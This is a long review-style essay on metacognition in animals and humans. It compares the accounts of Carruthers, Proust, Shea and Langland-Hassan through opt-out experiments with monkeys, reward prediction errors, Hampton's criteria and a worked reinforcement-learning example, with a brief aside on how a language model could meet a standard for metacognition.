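The explanation is most convincing where a memory is simply present or absent, and less clear where the remembered image is faint. The monkey then has to expect less than it would with a good image, so the quality of the image must somehow affect the forecast. Carruthers can say that a faint image yields a weak belief about what was on the screen, which lowers the forecast. Proust can answer that the forecast depends on how well the remembering is going, which is what she means by monitoring.

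Carruthers also notes that a second task that demands attention disrupts macaques' opting out. He would expect this if opting out involves rehearsing actions in working memory, but any account on which opting out requires attention predicts it too.

### What capuchins do when guessing stops paying

Capuchin monkeys seemed at first to lack the ability. Beran, Smith and colleagues gave them two versions of the pixel task, and the capuchins easily used a third response when it meant "medium density" but hardly ever when it let them decline the trial. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues argued in *Metacognition is Prior* (2009) that this is evidence against Carruthers's view, because capuchins are good at first-order tasks and should manage to opt out if that were just another first-order response.

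Carruthers and the philosopher Brendan Ritchie suggested in 2012 that capuchins simply mind risk less. With two options, a monkey that guesses still gets food half the time. In 2016, Beran and colleagues published a version with six options, where a guess succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. The capuchins began to use the opt-out response adaptively.

The opt-out threshold formula shows how this could happen without any change in the monkeys. Let food be worth 1, a time-out −*c*, and declining 0. Answering is then better than declining when the chance of success exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). For a capuchin that hardly minds waiting, with *c* at 0.3, the threshold is 0.23. It should therefore guess blindly between two options, where the chance of success is 0.5, but decline to guess among six, where the chance is 0.17. For a macaque that hates waiting, with *c* at 1.2, the threshold is 0.55,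 so it should decline blind guesses in both versions. These values of *c* are invented, but they show that one attitude to risk can produce both the early failure and the later success.

The species still differed in another experiment with six items. *What are my chances* reports that every rhesus macaque selectively avoided the hardest trials, while most capuchins declined trials only sometimes and less often than the macaques. This is what we would expect if capuchins care less about time-outs. Results with capuchins are still inconsistent, according to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*. For example, two capuchins in a memory task escaped more trials after longer delays, as expected, but still accepted trials they were likely to fail.

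The six-item result removes the objection based on capuchins, and Carruthers and Ritchie deserve credit for identifying risk as the difference beforehand. But it doesn't show that the monkeys appraise risk *instead of* monitoring their uncertainty. A capuchin that monitored its uncertainty and didn't much mind waiting would also guess between two options and decline to choose among six. On Proust's account, too, the decision criterion depends on the stakes.

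### Curiosity without a thought about ignorance

Monkeys also look for information they lack. A macaque that knows food is in one of two places, but not which, will search before choosing. A person who did the same would explain that she looked because she didn't know where the food was and wanted to find out. This explanation attributes two metacognitive states to her, a belief about her own ignorance and a desire for knowledge. Many researchers explain the macaque's behavior the same way.

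Carruthers thinks it is wrong for both. In his view, curiosity is a motivating state, somewhat like fear, whose content is a question. Someone curious about the new couple next door is in a state whose content is *who they are* or *what they are like*. She doesn't need a thought about what she knows of them. The state inclines her to look out of the window or start a conversation, just as fear inclines her to run, and it can also lead her to plan. It normally lasts until she acquires a belief that answers the question or a stronger motive takes over.

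A lack of information can trigger such a state even if the animal doesn't represent that lack. Carruthers and Williams describe a hungry bird that searches its memory for a place where it hid food and finds none. The failed search prompts the question *where food is*, and the bird starts to forage. The bird responds to its ignorance, but the question it pursues is about food.

Carruthers and Williams offer a possible explanation for why nearly all philosophers and psychologists describe curiosity as a desire for knowledge, even if it is something simpler. They propose that human mindreading starts with a small stock of basic concepts, such as THINK, WANT, SEE, HEAR and TELL. CURIOSITY isn't among them, so people have to build it from the others, perhaps as WANT TO THINK, which makes curiosity look like a desire about one's own thoughts.

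Some of the evidence comes from creatures that few people credit with metacognition. Pigeons will accept a smaller reward to learn a few seconds early whether any reward is coming, even though knowing doesn't make it more likely. Ten-month-old infants who have seen an object apparently pass through a solid wall will bang it on a surface when they get hold of it, while those who have seen it hang unsupported in the air will drop it repeatedly. It is natural to describe these infants as asking whether the object is solid, or whether it floats. But the argument has less force against Proust, who already credits rats with monitoring their own decisions. She could accept that the infants are asking these questions and still hold that an unsuccessful search of memory produces a signal that prompts them to ask.

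The account also has to explain why capuchins fail tasks in which they should look before choosing, although macaques and apes pass. Carruthers and Williams attribute the difference to cognitive style, since capuchins try everything very quickly and macaques are more cautious. This may be true, but it is an explanation after the fact.

Carruthers and Williams propose a direct test of whether searching for information is metacognitive. People would search while either making explicit confidence judgments or doing an equally hard task that isn't about their own minds. If the search is metacognitive, the confidence judgments should interfere with it more than the other task does. Carruthers and Williams predict no difference.

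### Mindreading turned on oneself

Carruthers thinks people get metacognition by applying to themselves the mindreading they use on others. A woman who hears her own voice trail off can conclude that she is unsure, just as she would conclude that a hesitant witness is unsure. She has more evidence in her own case, but she still has to interpret it. Carruthers and Williams think people overlook this because they assume that their own minds are transparent to them.

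The theory predicts that people with impaired mindreading will opt out as well as anyone else but judge their own uncertainty less accurately. An experiment with autistic adults, which Carruthers co-authored, tested this.

He and Williams also argue from evolution. Human metacognition is at best weakly accurate, develops late, varies between cultures, and depends on teaching and on strategies individuals invent for themselves. Mindreading, by contrast, develops in infancy and seems to be universal. Humans depend heavily on learning from one another, so any inherited ability to monitor and improve one's learning should have been very useful to them. If the ancestors we share with monkeys had possessed even the beginnings of such an ability, natural selection should have made it fast and reliable by now.

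Exact arithmetic looks like a counterexample, because it also develops late and depends on teaching, even though many animals have a sense of approximate number. Carruthers and Williams reply that exact number is probably only a few thousand years old, too recent for selection to have acted on the older ability, whereas people and their ancestors have always had to learn from others.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because the evidence of poor accuracy comes mostly from explicit judgments. The undergraduates who ranked questions by feeling of knowing, for instance, were predicting their performance on a future test. Proust can reply that selection did sharpen the procedural ability, and that people use it well whenever they slow down over a difficult choice. The same reply applies to Perner's evidence, because it concerns when children can report their own knowledge.

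Couchman and colleagues reverse the evolutionary argument. If mindreading had evolved first, they ask, how could a creature with no experience of its own desires have thought that Johnny *wants* a cookie? They find it more plausible that animals first understood their own minds and then extended this understanding to others. They add that no known species can read minds but lacks metacognition.

Neither point is decisive. If THINK and WANT are basic concepts of the mindreading system, as Carruthers and Williams suppose, a creature could use them to predict what others will do without first recognizing thoughts and wants in itself. The claim about species holds only if the animals that decline hard trials count as metacognitive, which is the point at issue.

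### The gatekeeper

Couchman and colleagues also criticize Carruthers's 2008 explanation of opting out. He proposed that some animals have a "gate-keeping" mechanism that handles conflicts between plans of nearly equal strength. Suppose a monkey's tendency to press "dense" has a strength of 0.52 and its tendency to press "sparse" a strength of 0.48. Without this mechanism, the monkey presses "dense", but if the mechanism requires a gap of at least 0.1, the monkey presses neither and looks for more information.

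Couchman and colleagues think Carruthers has described metacognition under another name. The gatekeeper assesses whether the outputs of first-order cognition are likely to produce a correct response and changes the animal's strategy if they aren't, which they say meets the definition of a second-order process. They also think Carruthers relied on the oldest experiments. In a 2006 study, Smith and colleagues had separated monkeys' opting out from the stimulus and reward cues that could have built up the first-order tendencies Carruthers proposed.

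Carruthers's answer is the distinction he drew, in a 2014 comment on a later paper by Smith, between acting on a process and representing it. As an executive process, the gatekeeper can do the first without the second. If two people push on a swing door from opposite sides with nearly equal force, the door stays shut because the forces nearly cancel, though nothing in it represents them. Similarly, a gatekeeper can block two evenly matched plans without assessing whether either is correct. Carruthers's later explanation doesn't need a gatekeeper, because the opt-out symbol seems better by comparison when both keys seem bad. That explanation also covers new tasks, since a monkey can imagine a new action as easily as a familiar one.

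The swing door shows that a mechanism can respond to balance without representing it, but it doesn't show that the monkey's brain works like the door. The comparison with salience is also imperfect. The salience system reacts to what a perception represents about the world, such as that someone said your name. The strength of a plan is not part of what the plan is about, so a mechanism that reacts to strength is reacting to a property of the mental state itself. Proust's theory is built on properties of this kind. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, also rejects identifying metacognition with the gatekeeper, though his concern is with animal consciousness. Carruthers has since conceded some ground on simple signals of this sort.

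### Reading one's own behaviour

*Submetacognition*, a paper for a 2026 conference, extends the deflationary approach to self-control in humans as well as other animals. It borrows its name and method from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who argued in 2014 that much apparent mindreading is "submentalising". For example, a low-ranking ape may lead a dominant one to the worse of two food sources. It can do this by following where the dominant ape is looking and where the food is, without thinking about what the dominant ape believes.

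The 2026 paper extends this to the self, calling it "submetacognising". It argues that a creature rarely or never needs to represent its mental states to guide its own actions flexibly, because access to its own behaviour is enough. A monkey might notice that its hand is wavering between two keys and decline to choose. The paper applies this account to choices between two options, recognising oneself in a mirror, taking another's perspective, and planning. It then attributes what is special about humans to the changes they make to their environment.

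This differs from Carruthers's explanation of opting out, in which the monkey thinks about keys and outcomes and doesn't have to observe itself. It is closer to his account of human self-knowledge, in which people infer their own states from what they can observe. But the paper's proposal includes "inner observation" of behavioural states. A wavering hand is behaviour, but an inner hesitation that never affects the hand looks much like the cues that Proust calls metacognitive. Unless the proposal can distinguish the two, it differs from her account only in not calling the mechanism metacognitive.

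### What a network would have to represent

Carruthers would not take a neural network's abstaining when it is likely to be wrong as strong evidence of metacognition. Suppose a language model's token probabilities are divided between "Canberra" and "Sydney", and training has taught it to answer "I don't know" in such cases. Its uncertainty about Australia causes it to abstain, as a monkey's uncertainty about pixels causes it to decline a trial. The model may not imagine outcomes or feel averse to them, as the monkey does in Carruthers's explanation, but like the monkey, it doesn't have to represent its own uncertainty.

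The sentence "I don't know" is about the speaker's own state, but Carruthers's treatment of human reports also applies to models. A model could have learned to write the sentence after obscure questions because people do. Even an accurate report could come from a different process than the one that made the model abstain. To meet his standard, the network would have to represent one of its own states, and that representation would have to affect what the network does.

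A language model could meet Carruthers's standard for conceptual metacognition in the way he thinks people do. A model that has written "1912, or perhaps 1913" can read those words back and conclude that it is unsure, as it might conclude about a human author who had written them. This would be self-directed mindreading if the model has a concept of being unsure that it applies to others as well as itself. The model needs no special access to its activations to do this, so the standard is in this respect easier for a language model to meet than for a monkey.

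The other way is a nonconceptual representation of the network's own processing. An activation direction that varies with the chance of error would not be enough evidence of one, because it might only encode that the question is obscure. Researchers would have to find a signal whose function in the network is to indicate how its processing is going, and which can therefore misrepresent it. For example, the signal might indicate close competition between answers when there was none, and the model might then abstain. A signal that can misrepresent the model's state in this way is about that state in the sense Carruthers requires.

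## Positions between the two

Proust and Carruthers both explain opting out without metarepresentation, which leaves open whether brains contain nonconceptual representations of their own states. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2012) that they do, and that learning from reward, a much simpler process than opting out, involves them.

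### Prediction errors

A representation can be about another representation without being about its content. A blog post with the same title as Shea's paper, *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), illustrates this with a price tag. You are thinking about the tag's form if you notice that it came out of a dot-matrix printer, and about its content if you notice that the price is lower than last week's.

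Under Shea's test, a state is a metarepresentation if its correctness condition or satisfaction condition concerns the content of another representation, whether or not the creature has any concepts. A *correctness condition* is how things would have to be for a representation to be accurate. Instructions instead have a *satisfaction condition*, which is what would have to happen for the instruction to be carried out.

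Shea applies the test to dopamine neurons in the midbrain. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published recordings from monkeys that had learned to expect a squirt of juice about a second after a signal, such as a flash of light. When juice arrived without the signal, the neurons fired in a burst. When the signal came first, they fired at the signal and did not react to the juice. When the signal came but the juice did not, their firing dropped when the juice was due. Neurons that simply registered pleasure would have fired for expected juice too. Neuroscientists now widely agree that these neurons carry a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected.

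The learning rule that Starkweather and Uchida describe has the same form as the rule for confidence prediction errors in Proust's account, with the reward received (*r*) and the reward expected (*V*) in place of present and expected confidence:

error = *r* − *V*, and the new *V* = *V* + *a* × error.

Suppose *a*, the speed of learning, is 0.2, and a monkey expects 4 drops of juice from pressing a lever but gets 10. The error is +6, and the monkey will expect 5.2 drops next time. If it gets 10 again, the error is +4.8 and the expectation rises to 6.16. If the third press gives no juice, the error is −6.16 and the expectation falls to about 4.93.

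The same 10 drops would have produced no error if the monkey had expected 10, and an error of −5 if it had expected 15, so the signal can't just represent the juice. Shea thinks it has two contents. The first describes how much the reward just received differs from the reward that the monkey's stored representation led it to expect from this action. The second is an instruction to revise that representation up or down in proportion. Both concern the content of another representation, so each passes his test.

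One objection is that the error is only a comparison between two quantities in the world. A shopper who says that bread is more expensive than usual relies on her memory of past prices, but she is talking about bread. Perhaps the error of +6 similarly means only that this delivery was 6 drops above the lever's average.

That reading gives the wrong result when the stored expectation is mistaken. Suppose the lever delivers 10 drops on average, but the monkey expects 4 because it hasn't used the lever much, and it then receives 10. If +6 meant "6 above the lever's average", the signal would be false, because the delivery was exactly average. But the learning system has worked as it should, by raising an expectation that was too low, and on Shea's reading the signal is true.

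A critic can make a more modest claim, that the signal represents the difference between two amounts of juice, 10 drops and 4 drops, even if the 4 comes from the monkey's memory. Similarly, when a calculator subtracts a stored 4 from 10 and displays 6, the 6 depends on what was in the memory but isn't about the memory. This argument works fairly well against the descriptive half of Shea's claim. It works less well against the instruction, which can be carried out only by changing what the monkey's stored representation represents. The critic would have to deny that the signal is an instruction and treat it as a mere cause, like the turning of a screw that resets a thermostat.

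The answer therefore depends on how much it takes for a signal to have content. With a generous theory, metarepresentation is very common. Prediction-error learning was an algorithm in computer science before anyone found it in the brain, so a program that runs it would have the same claim to metarepresentation as a monkey, provided that its stored values represent anything. (Langland-Hassan worries that such a generous standard would make jumping rope metacognitive.)

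### A feeling about one's own inferences

Learning how much juice a lever delivers is very different from being unsure of one's own thinking. Shea comes closer to such uncertainty in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, where he asks what makes an inference more than one thought causing another. He borrows the philosopher Paul Boghossian's example of a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks "I'm having so much fun", finds himself concluding "but there's so much suffering in the world". The meaning of the first thought causes the second, but the second doesn't seem to him to follow. Similarly, a student can understand every line of a proof without seeing why one line leads to the next.

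Boghossian thinks that someone who draws an inference takes the conclusion to follow from the premises. If this is a belief, it seems to require concepts that young children lack. It also leads to a regress, because the belief becomes a further premise, and the thinker then has to appreciate that the conclusion follows from the longer list. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith explains inference using only first-order states and says that real inference is more flexible than mere causation. Shea replies that flexibility doesn't explain why some steps seem to the thinker to follow and others do not.

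He proposes that a *feeling of reliability* accompanies each conscious step of inference. The premises trigger a disposition to draw the conclusion, together with a feeling, strong or weak, that the step is a good one. The feeling then affects how strongly the thinker is inclined to draw the conclusion, how confident she is in it, and whether she stops to reconsider. She doesn't need to identify the form of the argument, because the feeling comes from making the step and depends partly on how fluently she makes it.

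For example, most people find it easier to go from "if the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom" and "it is green at the top" to "it is red at the bottom" than to go from the same conditional and "it is not red at the bottom" to "it is not green at the top". Both steps are valid. Shea suggests that the difference in ease comes with a difference in felt reliability, which people learn from what happens when they reason in a certain way. Contradictions, disappointed expectations and, perhaps most of all, other people's reactions lower it. Students starting a logic course often reason from "if wood is less dense than water, it floats" and "wood floats" to "wood is less dense than water". This pattern is invalid, although it often leads to true conclusions. With exercises and feedback it becomes less fluent, and presumably feels less safe.

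The feeling is different from confidence in the conclusion. Someone might reason that mammals bear live young, that the platypus is a mammal, and that the platypus therefore bears live young. She may feel that the step is good and still doubt the result. She should then go back to the premises, and she'll find that the first one is false.

Most of the evidence available to Shea concerns people's confidence in their conclusions. In experiments on reasoning, people who felt less sure of their first, automatic answer were more likely to think further. Their confidence depended heavily on how easily the answer came, but it was also higher when the conclusion followed validly. This makes it plausible that people register the quality of the inferential step itself, but does not show that they feel it separately from their confidence in the conclusion. Shea hypothesizes that a feeling of reliability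 accompanies every inference between conscious representations.

Shea thinks the feeling represents something like "this transition is reliable", where a reliable transition is one whose conclusion is likely to be correct if its premises are. Correctness depends on what the premises and conclusion mean, so the feeling counts as a metarepresentation by his test. The thinker doesn't need concepts of inference or truth to have the feeling. His account also blocks the regress, because the feeling only has to be accurate often enough to be useful, and nothing has to check it.

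This challenges Proust's vehicle theory, which holds that metacognitive feelings represent properties of a process, such as its speed, and not its content. Shea can agree that speed produces the feeling and still deny that the feeling is about speed. A smoke alarm reacts to particles in the air, but people install it to detect fire, so it gives a false alarm when burnt toast sets it off. Similarly, if a feeling of being right exists because it helps people rely on good answers, it is mistaken when a wrong answer comes quickly, even though it reacted correctly to the speed. Proust needs the feeling to be open to this kind of error, since she wants it to help control the quality of information. She could accept Shea's account of what the feeling represents and insist only that it isn't a metarepresentation in her conceptual sense, but then much of the disagreement would be about how to use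 the word "metarepresentation".

Shea also accepts the evidence that rats, monkeys and infants monitor their own decisions and memories, but he notes that nobody has firmly established, particularly for animals, that they do this through feelings.

### What Carruthers came to accept

Carruthers agrees with Shea that a creature can represent its own mental states without having concepts of them. His paper *Explicit Nonconceptual Metacognition* (2021) criticises Shea's examples and proposes the appraisal of mental effort instead. He developed the idea with David Williams in *Model-Free Metacognition* (2022).

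Carruthers and Williams borrow the term "model-free" from research on learning. A model-free learner stores an estimate of how much reward an action brings but does not represent why. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes the system behind Shea's prediction errors this way. Model-based metacognition uses at least a simplified model of one's own mind, in which, for example, memories fade and attention can wander. Model-free metacognition represents a mental state or process without such a model, much as a dashboard warning light can indicate an overheated engine to a driver who knows nothing about engines.

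Carruthers and Williams find no good evidence of model-based metacognition in animals. The studies they review suggest that people don't judge their own confidence with the mental resources they use in the kinds of tests researchers give to animals. If so, success on those tests isn't a simpler version of what people do when they judge themselves. They do accept two cases of model-free metacognition.

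One example is mental effort. People and many other animals decide how much attention to spend on a task. Carruthers and Williams think these decisions depend on a signal that represents how much of the creature's executive resources, such as working memory and controlled attention, is in use. The signal is an *analog magnitude*, meaning it varies by degree, as the length of a column of mercury varies with temperature. Suppose an easy task brings a reward of 3 and takes an effort of 1, while a hard one brings 5 and takes 4. Subtracting effort from reward gives 2 for the easy task and 1 for the hard one, so the easy task is the better choice. If the hard task's reward rises to 7, its result rises to 3, and it becomes the better choice.

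The opt-out task also involves weighing costs against rewards, so it may seem odd to call one choice metacognitive and not the other. The difference lies in what the quantities stand for. In Carruthers's explanation of opting out, the monkey's choice depends on the chance of food and the length of a time-out, which are facts about the world. To decide whether a task is worth the effort, the creature needs something that tells it how hard its own mind is working. The same crossword puzzle tires a beginner and hardly troubles an expert, so the letters on the page don't determine the cost. (By this standard, a reasoning model that wrote more steps for harder problems would still need some representation of its own load.)

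A sceptic could look for a first-order explanation here too. Concentrating on a crossword means not doing other things, and the drawback of effort may just be losing the value of those other things. But a creature has to estimate that loss, which depends partly on how much of its limited capacity the task takes up. The sceptic can leave out the signal only by finding something in the world that varies in the same way.

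The other case is the signal with the content *unknown*. In 2019, Carruthers and Williams treated the curiosity of a bird that can't remember where it hid food as only a question about food. In 2022, they held that failed memory searches, curiosity and interest do involve representing something as unknown. This matters because food can be buried or frozen regardless of what any bird remembers, but its location can only be unknown to someone, here the bird. The signal can also be wrong, for instance when the bird has the memory but fails to retrieve it.

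Carruthers and Williams still deny that monkeys monitor their own uncertainty when they decline difficult trials. They argue that a monkey shown a middling density of dots sees the dots clearly, and needs only a low estimate of its chances of success to prefer the symbol for declining the trial. The monkey hasn't searched for something and failed to find it, so its choice doesn't require an *unknown* signal.

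The argument is less secure for memory tests. If one of Hampton's monkeys tries to remember the picture and gets nothing back, its situation is very like the bird's, and the signal that Carruthers and Williams attribute to the bird could also make the monkey decline. They can reply that the monkey doesn't need the signal, because a missing image already makes the test look unattractive. But a missing memory of where food is might also be enough to send the bird foraging, as they argued in 2019. Unless an experiment can tell the two cases apart, it's hard to see why only the bird would need the signal.

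Carruthers now nearly agrees with Proust about what happens in an animal when a memory search fails, but they disagree about why it counts as metacognition. Carruthers thinks it counts because the animal represents its own state, whereas Proust thinks it counts because the animal evaluates its own activity, which she thinks it can do without representing that activity as mental.

### From a hard question to "I don't know"

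Langland-Hassan accepts that the tasks in the animal experiments are first-order, but still defends the experiments' importance. A monkey that opts out of a trial may be judging only that the trial is difficult. He argues that this judgment is an essential part of what people do when they realise they don't know something.

Alex Byrne starts from an idea in the philosopher Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone asks whether you believe it's raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your beliefs. If you conclude that it's raining, you can safely say that you believe it is. Byrne turns this into a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. You can follow the rule without knowing that you are following it, and it requires only ordinary perception and inference, not an inner sense. Philosophers call such a procedure an *ascent routine*, because it goes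 up from a question about the world to an answer about the mind.

The rule doesn't cover ignorance. If you have no opinion on whether it's raining in San Francisco, looking outward won't give you a fact from which to infer that you have none. Langland-Hassan suggests inferring it from the difficulty of the question. His rule is that if a question is very difficult, you should believe that you don't know the answer. This means how difficult you find the question when you try it, not how hard it is for people in general. Most people can't give the fiftieth digit of pi, but someone who has memorised a hundred digits finds the question easy and should not conclude that she doesn't know.

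On Langland-Hassan's view, a creature without the concept of uncertainty can find a question hard and so decline it, but only someone who has the concept can go on to think "I don't know". He takes Proust's two-accumulator model to explain how a creature finds a question hard, and the same mechanism to be the starting point for human self-knowledge. He therefore rejects Proust's division between procedural metacognition and an importantly distinct conceptual ability that people apply to both themselves and others. He proposes a single capacity for self-directed metacognition, with procedural and conceptual parts, and treats mindreading of others as a separate ability. This also puts him at odds with Carruthers, who holds that people know their own minds by mindreading themselves.

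Proust calls ascent routines "very shallow, and indeed purely verbal". Langland-Hassan asks whether self-awareness gets much deeper than that. Proust credits conceptual metacognition with new powers, such as holding back from impulsive actions and rejecting what doesn't fit one's values. Langland-Hassan replies that a strong enough competing desire could also stop an impulsive action, without any thought about one's own mind. He would like to see a nonverbal task that only a creature with conceptual metacognition could pass, and knows of none.

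The rule needs some repair, because people can find a question difficult and still work out the answer, or not know the answer without finding the question difficult. Most people find 17 × 24 difficult, but after a minute's work they know that it is 408, so the rule should apply only to difficulty that remains after trying. People also recognise some kinds of ignorance at once. If you are asked what a stranger ate for breakfast, you have nothing to go on, and it is a stretch to call the question difficult. Most seriously, the rule never applies when a wrong answer comes easily. Someone who confidently answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia finds the question easy and concludes that she knows. People do make this mistake, which suggests that the rule describes a real route to self-knowledge, even if an unreliable one.

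Shea describes a similar route for inferences. A thinker who has the concept of reliability can apply it to her own reasoning based on how a step feels. Shea holds that this feeling is already about her own thinking before she has any concept for it, whereas Langland-Hassan holds that the monkey's judgment is about the question and only the person's further inference is about a mind.

The table compares these positions with those of the earlier sections.

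| Position | What metacognition requires | Verdict on the opt-out task |
|---|---|---|
| Perner | Reflecting on one's own mental states, using concepts of them | Not enough: the subject may judge only that the trial is difficult |
| Smith, Couchman and colleagues | A process that assesses whether first-order cognition is likely to succeed and changes strategy if not | Metacognitive, once experimenters have ruled out learned stimulus and reward cues |
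| Proust | Evaluating one's own cognitive activity by learned cues and feelings, without representing it as mental | Metacognitive, if the subject relies on cues from its own activity and not on the stimulus |
| Shea | A signal whose function is to track, for example, the reliability of one's own cognitive process, without concepts | Good evidence of metacognition in animals |
| Carruthers and Williams, 2019 | Representing some part of one's own cognition, with or without concepts | Not metacognitive: the animal appraises risk |
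| Carruthers and Williams, 2022 | The same, with or without a model of one's mind | Still no evidence of metacognition, though effort and failed memory searches do involve it |
| *Submetacognition* | Representing one's own mental states | Not metacognitive: access to one's own behaviour is enough |
| Langland-Hassan | In the full sense, applying a concept such as *uncertain* to oneself | First-order, but it tests an essential part of full metacognition |

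## Does the signal concern the subject or the task?

A monkey that declines a hard trial may be responding to its own uncertainty or to the difficulty of the trial. Perner argues that the two are hard to tell apart from behaviour, because internal states and external situations usually occur together. Someone who sees a snake freezes both because she is afraid and because the snake is frightening. Likewise, a monkey opts out both because it is uncertain and because the stimulus is unclear.

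### Hot rooms and hard trials

Perner compares judging that a trial is difficult to judging that a room is hot or that a person is attractive. A woman who says "this room is hot" relies on her own skin, and somebody else in the room may disagree, but she is talking about the room. A judgment of difficulty likewise depends on the state of whoever makes it, but it is about the trial rather than that state.

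Perner and Dienes, in *How to Assess Metacognition in Infants and Animals?*, explain why the problem is worse for one's own mind than for other people's. To predict whether a colleague will come to a meeting, you have to consider whether he knows about it. To predict whether you will go yourself, you only need to know about the meeting, not to think about the fact that you know. A correct prediction about the colleague is therefore some evidence that you represent his knowledge, but acting in line with your own knowledge isn't evidence that you represent it. They apply this to an experiment by Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter, in which chimpanzees and two-year-old children could look into several tubes before choosing the one with a reward in it. Both looked more often when they had not seen which tube held the reward, but Perner and Dienes reply that a lack of knowledge may simply lead to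 exploring, and knowledge to choosing.

Langland-Hassan finds no answer in Proust's 2013 book to the difficulty objection, and he extends the objection to her second accumulator. When that accumulator raises the threshold for answering, Proust interprets this as the subject adjusting how confident it must be to answer. One could just as well say that the subject has learned how hard a question can be and still be worth answering.

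Proust could say that difficulty is a strange thing to perceive in the world. A hot room and a hot bowl of soup share a physical property that a thermometer can measure, whereas two nearly equal lines and a picture the monkey has forgotten share only the trouble they give this monkey. That distinguishes difficulty from heat, but it doesn't answer Perner's other example, attractiveness. Attractive faces may also have little in common apart from their effect on the people who look at them, and we still attribute the attractiveness to the face.

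### Hampton's conditions

Experimenters have to exclude simpler explanations before they can ask whether a signal concerns the subject's difficulty or its uncertainty. Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009) sets out four criteria for a test of metacognition and three mechanisms that could let an animal pass without access to its own mental states. Proust combines these into seven conditions for endogenous metacognition, her term for self-evaluation that arises from the animal's own cognitive activity.

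| Condition | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| 1. The subject has a primary task that experimenters can score | There was no success or failure to be sensitive to |
| 2. Its performance varies from trial to trial | Every trial was equally easy or equally hopeless |
| 3. A second behaviour, such as declining, regulates the first | The subject is merely good at the task |
| 4. The second behaviour helps, so that the subject declines trials it would have failed | It declines at random, or because it likes that key |
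| 5. The result does not come from competition between responses | Declining wins by default when no answer attracts the subject strongly |
| 6. It does not come from cues in the environment | The subject has learned to avoid certain stimuli or delays |
| 7. It does not come from cues in the subject's behaviour | The subject reacts to its own wavering or slowness |

The first experiment in the field, which Smith and colleagues published in 1995, met only the first four. A dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2100 hertz and another for any tone from 1200 to 2099 hertz. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin used it mostly for tones just below 2100 hertz, where it made the most mistakes. Hampton points out that it could have learned that trials with those tones tend to go badly. It also wavered visibly on hard trials and could have used its wavering as a cue. Or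 it could have pressed the third paddle because neither of the others attracted it much. To test the first possibility, he suggests moving the whole task to a new range, with 3100 hertz against anything from 2200 to 3099. A dolphin that had learned which tones go badly would have to learn this again for the new range.

New stimuli rule out environmental cues as an explanation. Offering the choice before the subject sees the test rules out competition between responses, and largely rules out wavering, because the subject does not yet have responses to waver between. Hampton's 2001 picture-memory test with macaques used both controls. The monkeys saw new pictures every day and, after a delay, chose whether to take the test before it appeared. A correct answer earned a favoured food, and declining guaranteed a less desirable one. The monkeys did worse on trials where they had to take the test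 than on trials where they chose to. Hampton also included trials on which no picture had appeared, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test on those. He tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely remaining explanation.

There is also a more direct test for competition between responses. If a strong pull towards an answer is what stops an animal from looking for information, a better reward should strengthen the pull and reduce the looking. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that neither apes nor macaques behaved this way in the tube task. When the food was better, apes looked more often, even when they already knew where it was. (They may just enjoy looking at good food.)

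Langland-Hassan asks whether difficulty counts as an environmental cue in this scheme. If it does, the existing experiments violate the sixth condition. If it doesn't, we need an explanation of why the heat of a room would count as one.

Hampton's distinction between public and private information partly answers this question. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, only you can search your memory for it. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you go by your training and the child's age, and the friend could judge about as well as you. Whether a monkey has forgotten a picture is private in this sense, since an onlooker sees the same screen either way. But a private signal may still concern the task rather than the subject, because privacy only describes where information comes from. For example, only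 you can feel how hot a room is to you, but that feeling may still be about the room's temperature.

### A learner that knows only about dots

Couchman, Coutinho, Beran and Smith (2010) had tried to exclude learned cues in another way. They gave monkeys their rewards and time-outs only after a whole block of trials, so that no single answer had an immediate consequence. The monkeys still declined the hardest trials. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, replied with simulations in which plain reinforcement learning produced the same pattern.

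A small model of the same general kind, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Dot density runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 5 counting as sparse and 6 to 10 as dense. The learner is equally likely to perceive a pattern's density correctly, one step too low or one step too high. The pay-off is 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. For each *perceived* density, the learner stores the average pay-off of each response and updates it by the prediction-error rule.

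When the learner perceives 7, the true density is 6, 7 or 8, so "dense" is always right and its stored value climbs to 1. When it perceives 6, the true density is 5, 6 or 7, and "dense" is right two times in three. The stored value of "dense" settles at

2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3,

which is worse than declining. By symmetry, "sparse" settles at −1/3 for a perceived density of 5. The learner therefore declines whenever it perceives 5 or 6.

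If the learner now sees a pattern whose true density is 6, it perceives 5, 6 or 7 equally often, so it declines two times in three. At a true density of 7 it declines one time in three, and from 8 upwards it never declines. Monkeys also decline most often at the border. The learner is more accurate on the trials it accepts, too. At a true density of 6, it answers only when it perceives 7, and it is always right. If it had to answer every time, it would be right two times in three.

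This learner does not represent itself. Its stored values concern dots and the results of pressing keys. It can also cope with delayed feedback if it learned those values earlier, from immediate feedback, and if they generalize to similar patterns. But a strategy of monitoring one's own uncertainty reproduces the results equally well, so the simulations don't show which explanation is correct.

### Transfer to a new task

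The learner in the model has stored values only for dots, so they would not help it with a different task. Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace (2007) tested whether monkeys have the same limitation. They first trained macaques to bet on their own perceptual judgments, such as which of nine lines was the longest, and then gave them a memory task. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper on information seeking in an arctic fox, describes the design. A monkey saw six pictures, then nine at once, including one of the six. It touched the one it took to be familiar, and a blind guess would be right one time in nine. Before learning whether it was right, it chose one of two symbols. The high-confidence symbol brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the low-confidence symbol brought a small reward either way.

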